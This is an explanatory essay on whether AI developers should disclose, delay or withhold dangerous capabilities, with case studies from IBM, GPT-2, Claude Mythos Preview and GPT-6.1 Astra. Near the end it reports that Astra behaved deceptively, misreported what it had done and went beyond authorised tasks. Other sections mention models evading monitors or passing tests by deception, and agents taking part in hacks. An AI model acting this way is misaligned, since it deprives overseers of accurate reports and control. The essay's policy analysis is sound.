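Much of what experts could tell the public about AI is uncertain, and some communicators fear that admitting this would make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read about the number of unemployed people in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range,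 from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The table shows the average effects over all four experiments, compared with giving a single figure. The unit is the standard deviation.

| Outcome | Effect of a numerical range | Effect of a sentence admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
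| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range told people that the figure was uncertain and barely reduced their trust in its source. Saying that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust more, perhaps because it left readers to imagine how wrong the figure might be. Adding the word "estimated" preserved trust, but mostly because readers did not notice that it signalled uncertainty.

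The results were similar for immigration, a subject on which Britons disagree strongly. Participants who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty as others did. Van der Bles and colleagues then tested a real article on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some versions gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain (by 0.19 standard deviations), but the researchers detected no change in trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people, in which giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no impact on trust in its source.

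These results do not apply directly to extinction risk. They concern facts about the present, such as how many people are out of work, while the chance of extinction is a forecast. The ranges tested were also fairly narrow. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling the width of a range made little difference, but they did not test anything like "between 1% and 90%", which would fairly summarize what prominent AI researchers have said. BBC readers also already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.28 out of 7 on average. People trust the executives of AI companies much less, and might interpret the same admission of uncertainty from them as evasion.

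Being open about uncertainty can also mislead people. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, based on a change the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made to its advice in 2025. The agency had said that vaccines have no link to autism, but its new text said that a link could not be ruled out. People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the health authority less.

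This doesn't contradict Petersen's results. His participants learned about specific drawbacks, whereas the newer text stressed doubt about a question that research had largely settled. Experts have not settled how dangerous superintelligence would be, so a communicator who says this is accurate. Giving the public only the most alarming estimate, or only the most soothing, would be closer to the newer text's mistake.

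Some people also say that they have lost trust because officials were not candid. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 265 said that communication by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 160 of those 265 (61%), or about a fifth of the whole sample, felt that key information had been missing. They were explaining their own attitudes after the event, and people who already distrusted vaccines might well blame officials.

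### What people did in 2026

The AI disclosures of 2026 partly tested the claim that disclosure causes panic. The test was weak at first because many people had not heard of the hack that OpenAI disclosed in July. But by late September, most Americans had followed news of the calls for a slowdown, so the autumn is better evidence of how people behave once they know.

The most visible response was a series of protests in San Francisco, several of them organised by a group called Stop the AI Race.

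| Date in 2026 | Protest | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|
| March | March from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI | Nearly 200 (organiser's count) |
| 11 July | March from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Between "over 200" and about 400 |
| 17 September | March from OpenAI to Anthropic and City Hall | Dozens |
| 19 November | Protest at Anthropic on the day its shares began trading | – |

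The higher July figure comes from Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) and the lower one from Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which cites the San Francisco Chronicle. Even 400 people would be a tiny share of a city of more than 800,000. The July march took place ten days before OpenAI revealed its agents' part in the hacks, so it cannot have been a response to that news. Marchers mentioned rents, job cuts and environmental harm as well as the danger to human existence.

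Only dozens of people joined the September march, in a week when a technology conference next to Anthropic's offices drew about 43,000. The march came five days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing and shortly after OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). If alarming news drove people to protest, one would expect this march to have been the largest. Comparing it with the July march isn't quite fair, since that one was on a Saturday and this one on a Thursday, but the turnout shows no sign of widespread alarm in the city.

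The protesters' demands were also specific. In July, Stop the AI Race wanted the head of every major laboratory to commit to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. In September, the marchers asked the mayor and the city's Board of Supervisors to declare a local state of emergency, called for an international treaty, and urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs. Hindustan Times describes onlookers who stayed to watch the July march from restaurant patios and balconies, many of them filming it on their phones.

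None of these accounts describes violence at the July and September marches. In November the demonstrators carried signs such as "Ban RSI", which refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade their own intelligence. A photograph in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) is labelled as showing arrested protesters, but people can be arrested for nonviolent acts such as blocking a doorway. Peaceful marches are poor evidence about attacks by individuals, who don't need a crowd. An attack on a laboratory or an executive would be a grave harm, but it would usually take planning, which distinguishes it from panic.

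Other people responded through their jobs or the courts. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and had pledged to donate his equity by November, according to a newsletter by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The same issue has a section on suing AI companies to make them stop. A lawsuit can take years, so it would be of little use to someone who thought society was about to collapse. Mowshowitz himself wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year, and mentioned that he was flying to Las Vegas for a few days' holiday, which shows that a person can take the danger very seriously without giving up ordinary plans.

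Anthropic had given some of the starkest warnings about AI's dangers, but its share offering still captivated investors, according to Africanews' *US* (2026), despite jittery markets and warnings of a technology bubble. Someone who fears a bubble expects AI to earn too little, which is nearly the opposite of expecting it to become too powerful. Demand for the shares doesn't show that investors dismissed the danger, since a buyer may care only that a dangerous model is also a capable one.

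Less visible changes are harder to attribute to the warnings. A student who expects AI to take over programming may switch to nursing, but enrolments also depend on wages and fees. A worker who fears losing her job would save more, while one who expects the end of the world might save less, so the two effects could cancel out in national figures. Calls to a mental health helpline would be more informative if staff recorded callers' worries and researchers compared the weeks before and after an announcement with the same weeks in earlier years.

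### The harms that remain

Little evidence supports the prediction that disclosure would cause mass flight and disorder. Disaster researchers rarely find such behaviour even when people's lives are in immediate danger, and in the autumn of 2026 there were repeated, well-publicised warnings and some small, organised protests. A much more shocking announcement could have a different effect, but anyone who wants to keep a danger secret for fear of panic should have to explain why disclosing it would cause panic when fires and floods mostly have not.

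The claim that disclosure causes panic is more plausible when people learn of a specific threat with a deadline and can escape it by acting before others do. Suppose a developer announced that its model could empty accounts at a particular bank and that the bank would need a week to fix the flaw. Many customers would reasonably try to withdraw their money that afternoon. If the developer said only that its model was dangerously good at finding flaws in banking software, customers would have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. The risk of a run therefore depends much more on the details and timing of a disclosure than on how frightening its subject is.

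Distress is a more serious concern for individuals than for public order. If a warning reached 100 million people and one in 10,000 became anxious enough to need professional help, that would be 10,000 people, some of whom might already have been ill. A poll of 2,000 adults would probably include none of them, so calm results would not show that the warning was harmless. Studies of anxiety about AI have so far measured general unease much better than illness.

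Fatalism is probably more common than panic, and it is easy to mistake for calm. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a truck driver who felt he could do nothing to control AI and said, "It's going to evolve." Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher also quoted in the article, was frustrated that the president opposed regulation. Both were worried, but Stewart could name someone who had the power to act and wasn't using it. An official who hears no outcry after a warning can't tell whether the public is reassured or, like the driver, thinks complaining would be useless.

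## Arguments for and against withholding or delaying disclosure

Fear of panic is a weak reason to keep a danger secret. Stronger reasons are that criminals might use the information, or that software companies might need a few weeks to repair a flaw before anyone else hears of it. The strength of these reasons depends on exactly what a developer wants to withhold.

### Four things a developer can withhold

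Suppose a company trains a model that finds serious flaws in widely used software and writes programs to exploit them. The company could withhold the model, the method for building it, its evidence of how dangerous the model is, or the fact that the model exists.

| What the company withholds | What an attacker could do with it | What other people cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Break into systems the same day | Use it for defence, or find abilities that the company missed |
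| The method | Build a similar model, given enough money and computing power | Reproduce the company's results |
| The evidence of danger | Learn which safeguards are weak, if the evidence is detailed | Check the company's claims about safety |
| The fact that the capability exists | Guess that such attacks are possible and look for a way | Prepare for attacks they have no reason to expect |

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold a model, because an attacker could start using it at once. It is a much weaker reason to hide the model's existence, because knowing that the model exists doesn't reveal any software flaws. The more dangerous the model is, the more software companies need to know that someone has built it. A company that withholds a model because it is too dangerous to release also needs a separate reason to hide the test results. Commercial secrecy has similar limits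 as a justification. A training method can be a valuable trade secret, but publishing a poor safety test result wouldn't help a rival build a model, though it may embarrass the company.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) reached different conclusions about different kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might make rivals hurry. He worried most about open code and open science in the last stages before superintelligence.

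Developers may need to withhold some safety information even when they disclose the rest. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations. A developer can usually describe the training without exposing a weakness, but an exact description of how it monitors a model could help a hacker avoid detection, or help a model do so if its goals differ from those the developer intended.

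### Knowledge that helps attackers

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom distinguished many kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, a country that learns that a nuclear bomb is possible knows that its own efforts to build one could succeed. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a dangerous possibility that people could already read about. If a government constantly discusses its defences against viral attacks, an enemy may conclude that viruses are a promising weapon.

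Publishing a model or a detailed method creates a data hazard, while announcing a capability creates an idea hazard. An announcement is therefore risky even if it contains no details, and how risky it is depends on what people already believe. If every major developer expects models to find software flaws within the year, rivals and well-funded attackers learn very little from the announcement, though it may still be news to a hospital with a two-person IT department.

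In 2018 Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* that one reason to suppress a harmful finding would be that it was difficult to discover but easy to reproduce. This reason would apply to a sentence that switches off a chatbot's safeguards, because an expert might need months to find it and anyone could copy it in seconds. It would not apply to a training method that requires a billion dollars' worth of chips, at least if the aim is to stop ordinary criminals. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told Axios that researchers should publish even potentially harmful work, along with a discussion of what could reduce the harm. A compromise is to publish the result but withhold the code or data.

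Secrecy can backfire by making information seem more valuable. Bostrom gave the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. His paper catalogued hazards without weighing them against the benefits of information, and he thought the best response was often to ignore the hazard. Showing that a disclosure creates an information hazard is therefore not enough to justify secrecy.

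### Time for repairs and for safety work

Security researchers who find a critical flaw generally tell the software's developers first and the public later, so that engineers can fix it before attackers learn of it. This practice, called responsible or coordinated disclosure, justifies a delay only while someone who can fix the flaw is working on it, because the delay doesn't protect anyone if the developer tells nobody.

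The practice also suits some dangers better than others. A software company can sometimes fix a program and update millions of computers within days. If a model can help people design a new virus, defenses such as vaccines or better ventilation could take years. Delaying disclosure by a few weeks would achieve little in that case, and waiting until the defenses were ready could leave the public uninformed for years. Governments would also find it hard to stockpile vaccines or refit buildings without explaining why.

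Another reason for secrecy is competition. In his paper on openness, Bostrom argued that if everyone had the same algorithms or code, developers would reach superintelligence closer together, and the leader might be unable to pause without losing its lead. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and must stop improving its system's capabilities for six months to make it safe. It would still be three months ahead at the end. If publishing its code had cut its lead to three months, a less careful rival would overtake it halfway through.

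This is a good argument against publishing code or methods, but the leader might keep most of its lead if it announced only what its system can do. Even that announcement can encourage rivals to invest more. Charnock and colleagues worry that if a developer reveals a large shift of computing power towards its own AI research, competitors may feel compelled to do the same. They suggest publishing such figures only in summary form, or giving them to regulators in confidence.

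Rivals sometimes need to know about a danger precisely because they are close behind. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that when a developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, all other leading developers should hear about it and pause work on similar models. They would also stop publishing related research, so that nobody else could quickly build such a model. The plan would disclose the evidence of danger but withhold information about how to build the model. It might fail if a developer that had fallen behind ignored the pause to catch up, but a developer unaware of the danger would have no reason to pause.

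Bostrom noted that openness about science has fewer drawbacks while superintelligence is far off, because the information would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered. A developer could therefore publish freely at first and stop when the danger grew. But if it can stop whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of later systems.

### Warning too early

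Campaigners and scientists have a different reason to hesitate, since an early warning may damage their credibility when they need it most. Suppose they persuade political leaders in 2023 that AI may cause extinction, and by 2028 AI has brought useful products and some familiar harms but no catastrophe. The leaders may be embarrassed that they took the warning seriously and reluctant to listen again, even if the risk is only then becoming acute.

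This can happen even when the warning is accurate. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% each year, the chance that none occurs in five years is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

After five years, the warning would more often than not seem mistaken, even though the risk had been enormous throughout. Listeners might also remember only the most dramatic date anyone mentioned.

People may not react this way. If AI keeps improving, they may think the early warnings were reasonable, or they may grow fond of products that have never harmed them and decide the critics were wrong. The polls are weak evidence against a lasting loss of credibility, since Americans' concern about extinction dipped after the warnings of 2023 but later mostly recovered. However, the pollsters did not ask whether people now distrusted those who gave the first warnings.

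Forecasters can usually best protect their credibility by saying that the date of a possible catastrophe is uncertain and explaining why some decisions cannot wait. This is hard to fit into a headline, but silence is also risky because the catastrophe may come early. The concern about credibility applies only to forecasts, not to a developer's report of what its model did in a test, because such a report makes no prediction that could fail.

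### What secrecy costs everyone else

People can't prepare for a capability they don't know about. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that if a company learns that its model can explain new ways to make biological weapons, biosecurity experts and government officials need to know immediately. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose such capabilities closer to when they first notice them, which may be long before release.

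Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in a 2025 post on training artificial general intelligence in secret that three to nine months would pass before a company announced such a system. That may sound short. But suppose that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every four months:

after 3 months: 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7 times as long

after 9 months: 2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8 times as long

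Officials who relied on what they had last heard would then be planning for a system that could handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the hidden one could. If the company used its system to speed up research and the doubling time fell to two months, then after nine months the hidden system could handle tasks about 23 times as long as the one officials knew about. The difference would be smaller if a rival announced a similar system in the meantime.

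The public also can't consent to a risk it has not heard of. Bostrom described a dispute between technocrats and supporters of direct democracy. The technocrats may worry that wide public debate will obstruct useful technology, as they think it did with genetically modified crops in Europe, while supporters of direct democracy think the stakes are too high to leave to programmers, executives and officials. Disclosure isn't the same as consent, because people who know about a danger may still have no way to refuse it. But they have to know about it before they can ask their representatives to refuse it for them.

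Outsiders can also find mistakes that developers miss. Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capabilities, because they get more objective feedback about what it can do. They can see when a system fails to write working code, but a system with a hidden dangerous tendency may pass every test they thought of. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often outsiders find something important.

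Published evidence can reveal that a safety claim is unproven. An independent analyst quoted by Transformer could not tell from OpenAI's tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's own definition of high biological risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Nobody outside the company could have raised this doubt if OpenAI had published only its conclusion.

Secrecy also gives power to the few people who share the secret. They can buy shares in firms that will benefit from a new capability, or lobby for rules before their opponents know what the rules are about. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes, wrote that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders, who naturally come to see publication as a threat to national security. Insiders may be right that publication is dangerous, but they are poorly placed to judge this alone. But openness doesn't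 always spread power. Bostrom pointed out that if superintelligence needed just one more insight, shared research would make it easier for a small group to supply that insight and control the result.

Finally, people may find out about the withheld information anyway and lose trust in whoever withheld it. The closest evidence is Petersen and colleagues' finding that vague reassurance about vaccines lowered trust in the health authorities. Discovering a concealed danger would probably anger people more than vague reassurance does. AI executives may think they have little trust left to lose, but government safety institutes and independent scientists have more to lose if they help to conceal the danger.

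### Delaying release while using the model internally

A company that delays release for safety reasons usually still uses the model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as upstream of public release, because a company's use of its best model for research influences which models the public gets later and how soon.

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) tentatively recommends that companies not delay release unless they also slow down development and internal use. It argues that the decisive mistake may happen well before release. If a model with unintended goals does most of a company's research, it could pass those goals on to a more capable successor. By the time the company tests that successor for release, the successor may be able to pass the tests by deception or influence the people who run them. Meanwhile, the public would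 see no reason to intervene, having seen only much weaker models.

On balance, the essay favours release over delay, but with little confidence. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Its effect over several years is less clear, because defenders also need practice with capable models, and a sudden jump in what the public can use may be more dangerous than steady progress. Release also helps other companies do AI research faster, which the essay calls plausibly the biggest drawback.

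A company could avoid some of these problems by disclosing what its internal model can do without releasing it. Officials would then know about the gap, and attackers would not have the model. The essay expresses doubt that limited access for selected outsiders would achieve most of the benefits of release, since people learn what a model can do when it is widely used. A written disclosure may inform regulators but leave most voters unaware, as OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack seems to have done at first.

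### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose the company's model has found 1,000 serious flaws in programs that hospitals, banks and households use. The programs' maintainers, some of whom are unpaid volunteers, can repair a total of 50 flaws a week. The company has four basic choices.

| Choice | Who gains | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model to everyone | Skilled defenders, attackers, and the company through sales | People whose software the maintainers have not yet repaired |
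| Announce the capability but keep the model and the flaws secret | Software makers who can strengthen their defences in general, and rivals who learn what is possible | Users, because maintainers still don't know where the flaws are |
| Tell only the maintainers about their flaws | Users of the programs that maintainers repair | Users of programs the company did not examine, and everyone if the list leaks |
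| Say nothing | The company, and any insider who wants to exploit the flaws | Everyone who uses the software, once someone else finds the flaws |

Full release helps both attackers and defenders, but attackers can act faster because they need only one flaw that still works, while the maintainers need 20 weeks to repair all the flaws. Release might still be the best choice if attackers already had a similar model, since keeping this one secret would then mainly hold back the defenders.

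Silence seems safe at first because nobody learns anything new. But the flaws remain in the software, and other people are looking for them. If the chance that an attacker independently finds a particular flaw is 5% a month, the chance that this happens within a year is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

Across 1,000 flaws, that would mean about 460 discoveries in a year, and the maintainers would have been unable to prevent any of them. Withholding disclosure therefore delays the harm at best, and users don't get the repairs that would have reduced it.

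Private notice to the maintainers is the strongest of the four choices, but its success depends on how fast they work. According to Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard, by 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, or about 12%. The final share will probably be higher, because maintainers may not have had time to repair the most recently reported flaws or may have repaired some without telling Anthropic. Even so, Help Net Security's *Anthropic* describes repair as the bottleneck. In an earlier scan of more than 1,000 projects, Anthropic's Mythos model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, and reviewers confirmed over 90% of the 1,752 serious ones they checked. A company that finds flaws this quickly could do more good by paying for repairs than by reporting more flaws.

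The other weakness of private notice is that someone has to decide who receives it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to look for flaws, and at first it required them to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic allowed them to share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been pressing for this privately, because the programme excluded most of them. Bank supervisors can require banks to install software repairs, even though they can't make the repairs themselves.

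The company could also combine private notice with a public announcement. It would send each maintainer the details of the flaws in their software, tell everyone else that the model exists and roughly how many repairs are coming, and advise them to install updates promptly. The announcement would give rivals and attackers a hint, but faster updates would probably be worth that risk unless the idea of such a model was new to them.

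These arguments do not determine when the company should release the model. Once the maintainers have repaired all 1,000 flaws, the company has no further reason to hide them, but the model can find new ones the following week. Delaying the release would help only if maintainers used the time to become permanently faster at repairing flaws, for example by using the model to write and test repairs.

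### Fixed deadlines

A deadline keeps a delay in disclosure from becoming permanent. Researchers in the software industry follow a longstanding convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if that comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the fix. Anthropic, whose policy follows this convention, notes that published flaws therefore lag behind what its models can do.

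In the example of the 1,000 flaws, the maintainers would have repaired about 650 after 90 days, and the other 350 would become public unrepaired. A deadline that suits one flaw can be dangerous when a model finds hundreds at once. According to Tech Brew, Microsoft complained of a "gotcha" in 2015 when Google kept to its 90-day deadline and published a flaw that Microsoft had not yet repaired. But if deadlines are flexible, a slow software maker can always ask for more time. A reasonable compromise might allow one extension, but only for maintainers who can show that they are working on the repair.

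Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of a model changes significantly. Without a fixed schedule, a company could put off a report by deciding that nothing significant had changed. A company could still avoid reporting a dangerous capability by never testing for it, so the rule would also have to specify which tests to run.

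### Confidential notice to government

A government can restrain a developer or warn hospitals without publishing a method that criminals could use. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware to governments, and argues that officials might otherwise not know that a catastrophically dangerous model existed. Voluntary notice is less reliable. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company only to "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, and leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

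Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured tiered disclosure, with general findings for the public and detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested a safe harbour, which would protect companies from legal consequences for reporting a danger before they had a remedy. This would encourage early reports, but it should not cover any negligence that a report reveals. Otherwise, a careless company could escape liability by confessing just before an accident became public.

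A government may have its own reasons to keep a confidential report secret. An intelligence agency that learns of 1,000 software flaws may want to keep some secret so it can use them for spying, and a government that wants to win an AI race may prefer that voters don't learn how risky the race is. Confidential notice would then inform a few more people but not the public. A legislature could reduce this danger by requiring that reports go to more than one agency, including one responsible for defending civilian systems, and that a public summary be released after a fixed time.

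### Independent evaluators

Officials and the public cannot easily check a company's report without access to the model. An outside evaluator with that access could confirm the report and publish a verdict while keeping the details confidential. Alaga and Schuett also suggest that a single auditor could test several companies' models and warn all the companies if one model failed. This might avoid some of the antitrust problems that could arise if competitors agreed among themselves to stop work.

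Confidentiality makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it can also leave the evaluator unable to warn anyone. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish may discourage a developer from examining its own practices closely, because it would have to reveal whatever it found. A contract could address both problems by letting the company keep the details private while requiring that the verdict be made public. The evaluator would also need the right to say publicly that the company had refused access, and funding that the company couldn't withdraw after a bad result.

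Evaluating a model creates some risk, because evaluators must sometimes try to make it behave dangerously to learn whether it can. Alaga and Schuett compare this to experiments in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. A careless evaluator could cause the accident the test was meant to prevent, so giving access to everyone who asks would be a mistake.

### Protection for employees

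If a company hides a model completely, regulators and evaluators won't know it exists, and an employee may be the only person who can tell them. Transformer argues that protecting employees who report extreme risks or breaches of the law would make companies' claims more credible, because companies that lied would be more likely to be caught.

An employee can usually warn of a danger without revealing how to cause it. She might tell a regulator that her company skipped its own safety tests and is using a model that can hack banks, without handing over the model or a list of flaws. The regulator could then demand the rest through a secure channel. A journalist lacks that power and might not know which details are dangerous to print, so it makes sense for the law to protect reports to regulators first. But if the law protects only those reports, an employee whose regulator does nothing must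 either keep quiet or risk her career by going public.

The law also has to protect warnings about legal conduct. Hiding a dangerous capability may break no rule, and a law that protected only reports of crimes would leave out the employee whose warning mattered most. A sensible test would be whether she reasonably believed the danger was serious. If she turned out to be wrong, her company would have to answer some unnecessary questions, but that harm is small compared with the harm from an unreported danger.

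## What developers have disclosed, delayed and withheld

Companies had to decide how to talk about machine intelligence long before anyone could build dangerous AI. Histories of AI often say that around 1960 IBM, then the leading computer maker, played down machine intelligence because the idea frightened its customers. There is reasonable evidence that IBM played it down, but weaker evidence that customers' fear was the reason.

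### IBM and its "big dumb machines"

In *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) calls this "the usual story" and says she first heard it from Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's draughts-playing program. In his version, the company's longtime head, Thomas J. Watson Sr., worried that loose talk about intelligent computers would scare customers away. But Watson died in June 1956, so he can't have been responsible for a change of policy around 1960. In another version, set under his son and successor, shareholders asked why IBM was paying for such frivolous research, and its marketing staff noticed that customers were afraid of "electronic brains".

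IBM did change its policy on AI. Its researchers had helped to organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that the company's interest then cooled, and that an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI, although work on chess and draughts continued. The book doesn't link the internal report to customers' fears about AI. IBM might have reached the same decision because the research cost money and produced nothing to sell.

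The fear was real enough for business magazines to discuss it. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, introduced the computer to readers of Fortune with references to Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. According to the historian Ensmenger (2010), however, resistance to computers inside companies came mostly from managers, whose own work was often most directly affected, and much less from ordinary workers. Managers presumably also had a say in whether their company bought a computer, so IBM's salespeople would have had good reason to reassure them.

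The best evidence that IBM played down machine intelligence comes from two decades later. McCorduck remembers full-page advertisements from about 1981 assuring an uneasy public that computers were big dumb machines that could never think. In 1983 a legislative assistant in Washington told her that IBM had approved of large government spending on new computers, provided nobody called them AI machines. That same year Ralph Gomory, IBM's head of research, told her the company had no bias against AI and had done excellent work on robotics and speech recognition.

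Both accounts could be true, since a company can do AI research without calling it AI. McCorduck had just criticised IBM in a book of her own, so she is not a neutral witness, and the assistant's remark is hearsay. Even on her account, IBM was managing how people thought about computers, not hiding a danger it knew about.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text from a sentence or two. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, its training code and the full dataset. It cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and was particularly worried that people would use the model to produce disinformation.

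OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The table gives their size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people rated how credible the models' texts were. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. The second of these, released in August, was almost as convincing as the full model.

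The absence of known misuse is hard to interpret. The delay may have given platforms time to prepare, or perhaps few propagandists wanted a tool that still produced text that drifted off topic. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since people who post machine-written text don't usually label it. The method did not stay secret for long. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the largest model.

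Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, predicted that others would be able to recreate the model. EFF took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold it, but objected to how the company did so. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before independent researchers could, and the press then ran headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The company had also published only a list of general risks, with no detailed assessment that others could examine or challenge. EFF wanted academics to have full access to the model.

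EFF's sharpest criticism was of OpenAI's description of the decision as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure delays publication so that a software maker can repair a flaw, and EFF pointed out that no software maker can repair society's vulnerability to convincing fake news. People would have to learn to recognise such text or develop tools to detect it, and both required knowing what the model could do. OpenAI had also set no date for publishing the rest.

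The objection was sound when EFF made it, but OpenAI's later conduct fitted the analogy somewhat better. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model after just under nine months, and in the meantime researchers used the intermediate versions to study detection. EFF also feared that other laboratories would take OpenAI's example as permission to publish less. Leading developers have since become more secretive, but they have also had billions of dollars at stake commercially, so OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 may have made little difference.

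### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but held it back because of its capabilities. The analogy with responsible disclosure fits Mythos much better than it fits GPT-2, because software makers can repair the flaws that Mythos finds. Project Glasswing let some of those repairs begin before any general release.

Anthropic had been using the model internally since 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, tested it in March, so at least a few outsiders knew of it before the public announcement. That announcement came five to nine weeks after internal use began. Daniel Kokotajlo had guessed that a company would wait longer, three to nine months, before announcing artificial general intelligence, though a company would have stronger reasons to keep that secret. Four months after the internal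 launch, Anthropic had still not released the model to the public.

By then the US government had begun to make similar decisions. Its export controls delayed the release of Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, and it restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a model in the same line as Claude Fable, to the public on 1 September. The government may have acted because of what it had learned from Mythos about such models, but the order of events alone doesn't establish that.

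*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, a view its author holds because they are very worried about AI. The author thinks the delay did more harm than good because Mythos posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. Once models can do most of a company's AI research, the author would even prefer companies to release each one publicly before using it for that research, the reverse of what Anthropic did.

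That is a very high standard for withholding a model. An attack that locked 50 hospitals out of their records would fall far short of a global catastrophe, but a company that expected its model to make such attacks easier would still have a good reason to delay release. The essay and Anthropic differ mainly on how to weigh such harms against the danger that the public and governments fall too far behind what companies have.

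Financial regulators complained that Project Glasswing excluded most of them. Their complaint suggests that when a developer withholds a model, those with systems to protect will put more pressure on it over whom it tells than over the decision to withhold.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of what people might do with it. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, citing the model's own behaviour. It had planned to release Astra in October as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

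*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

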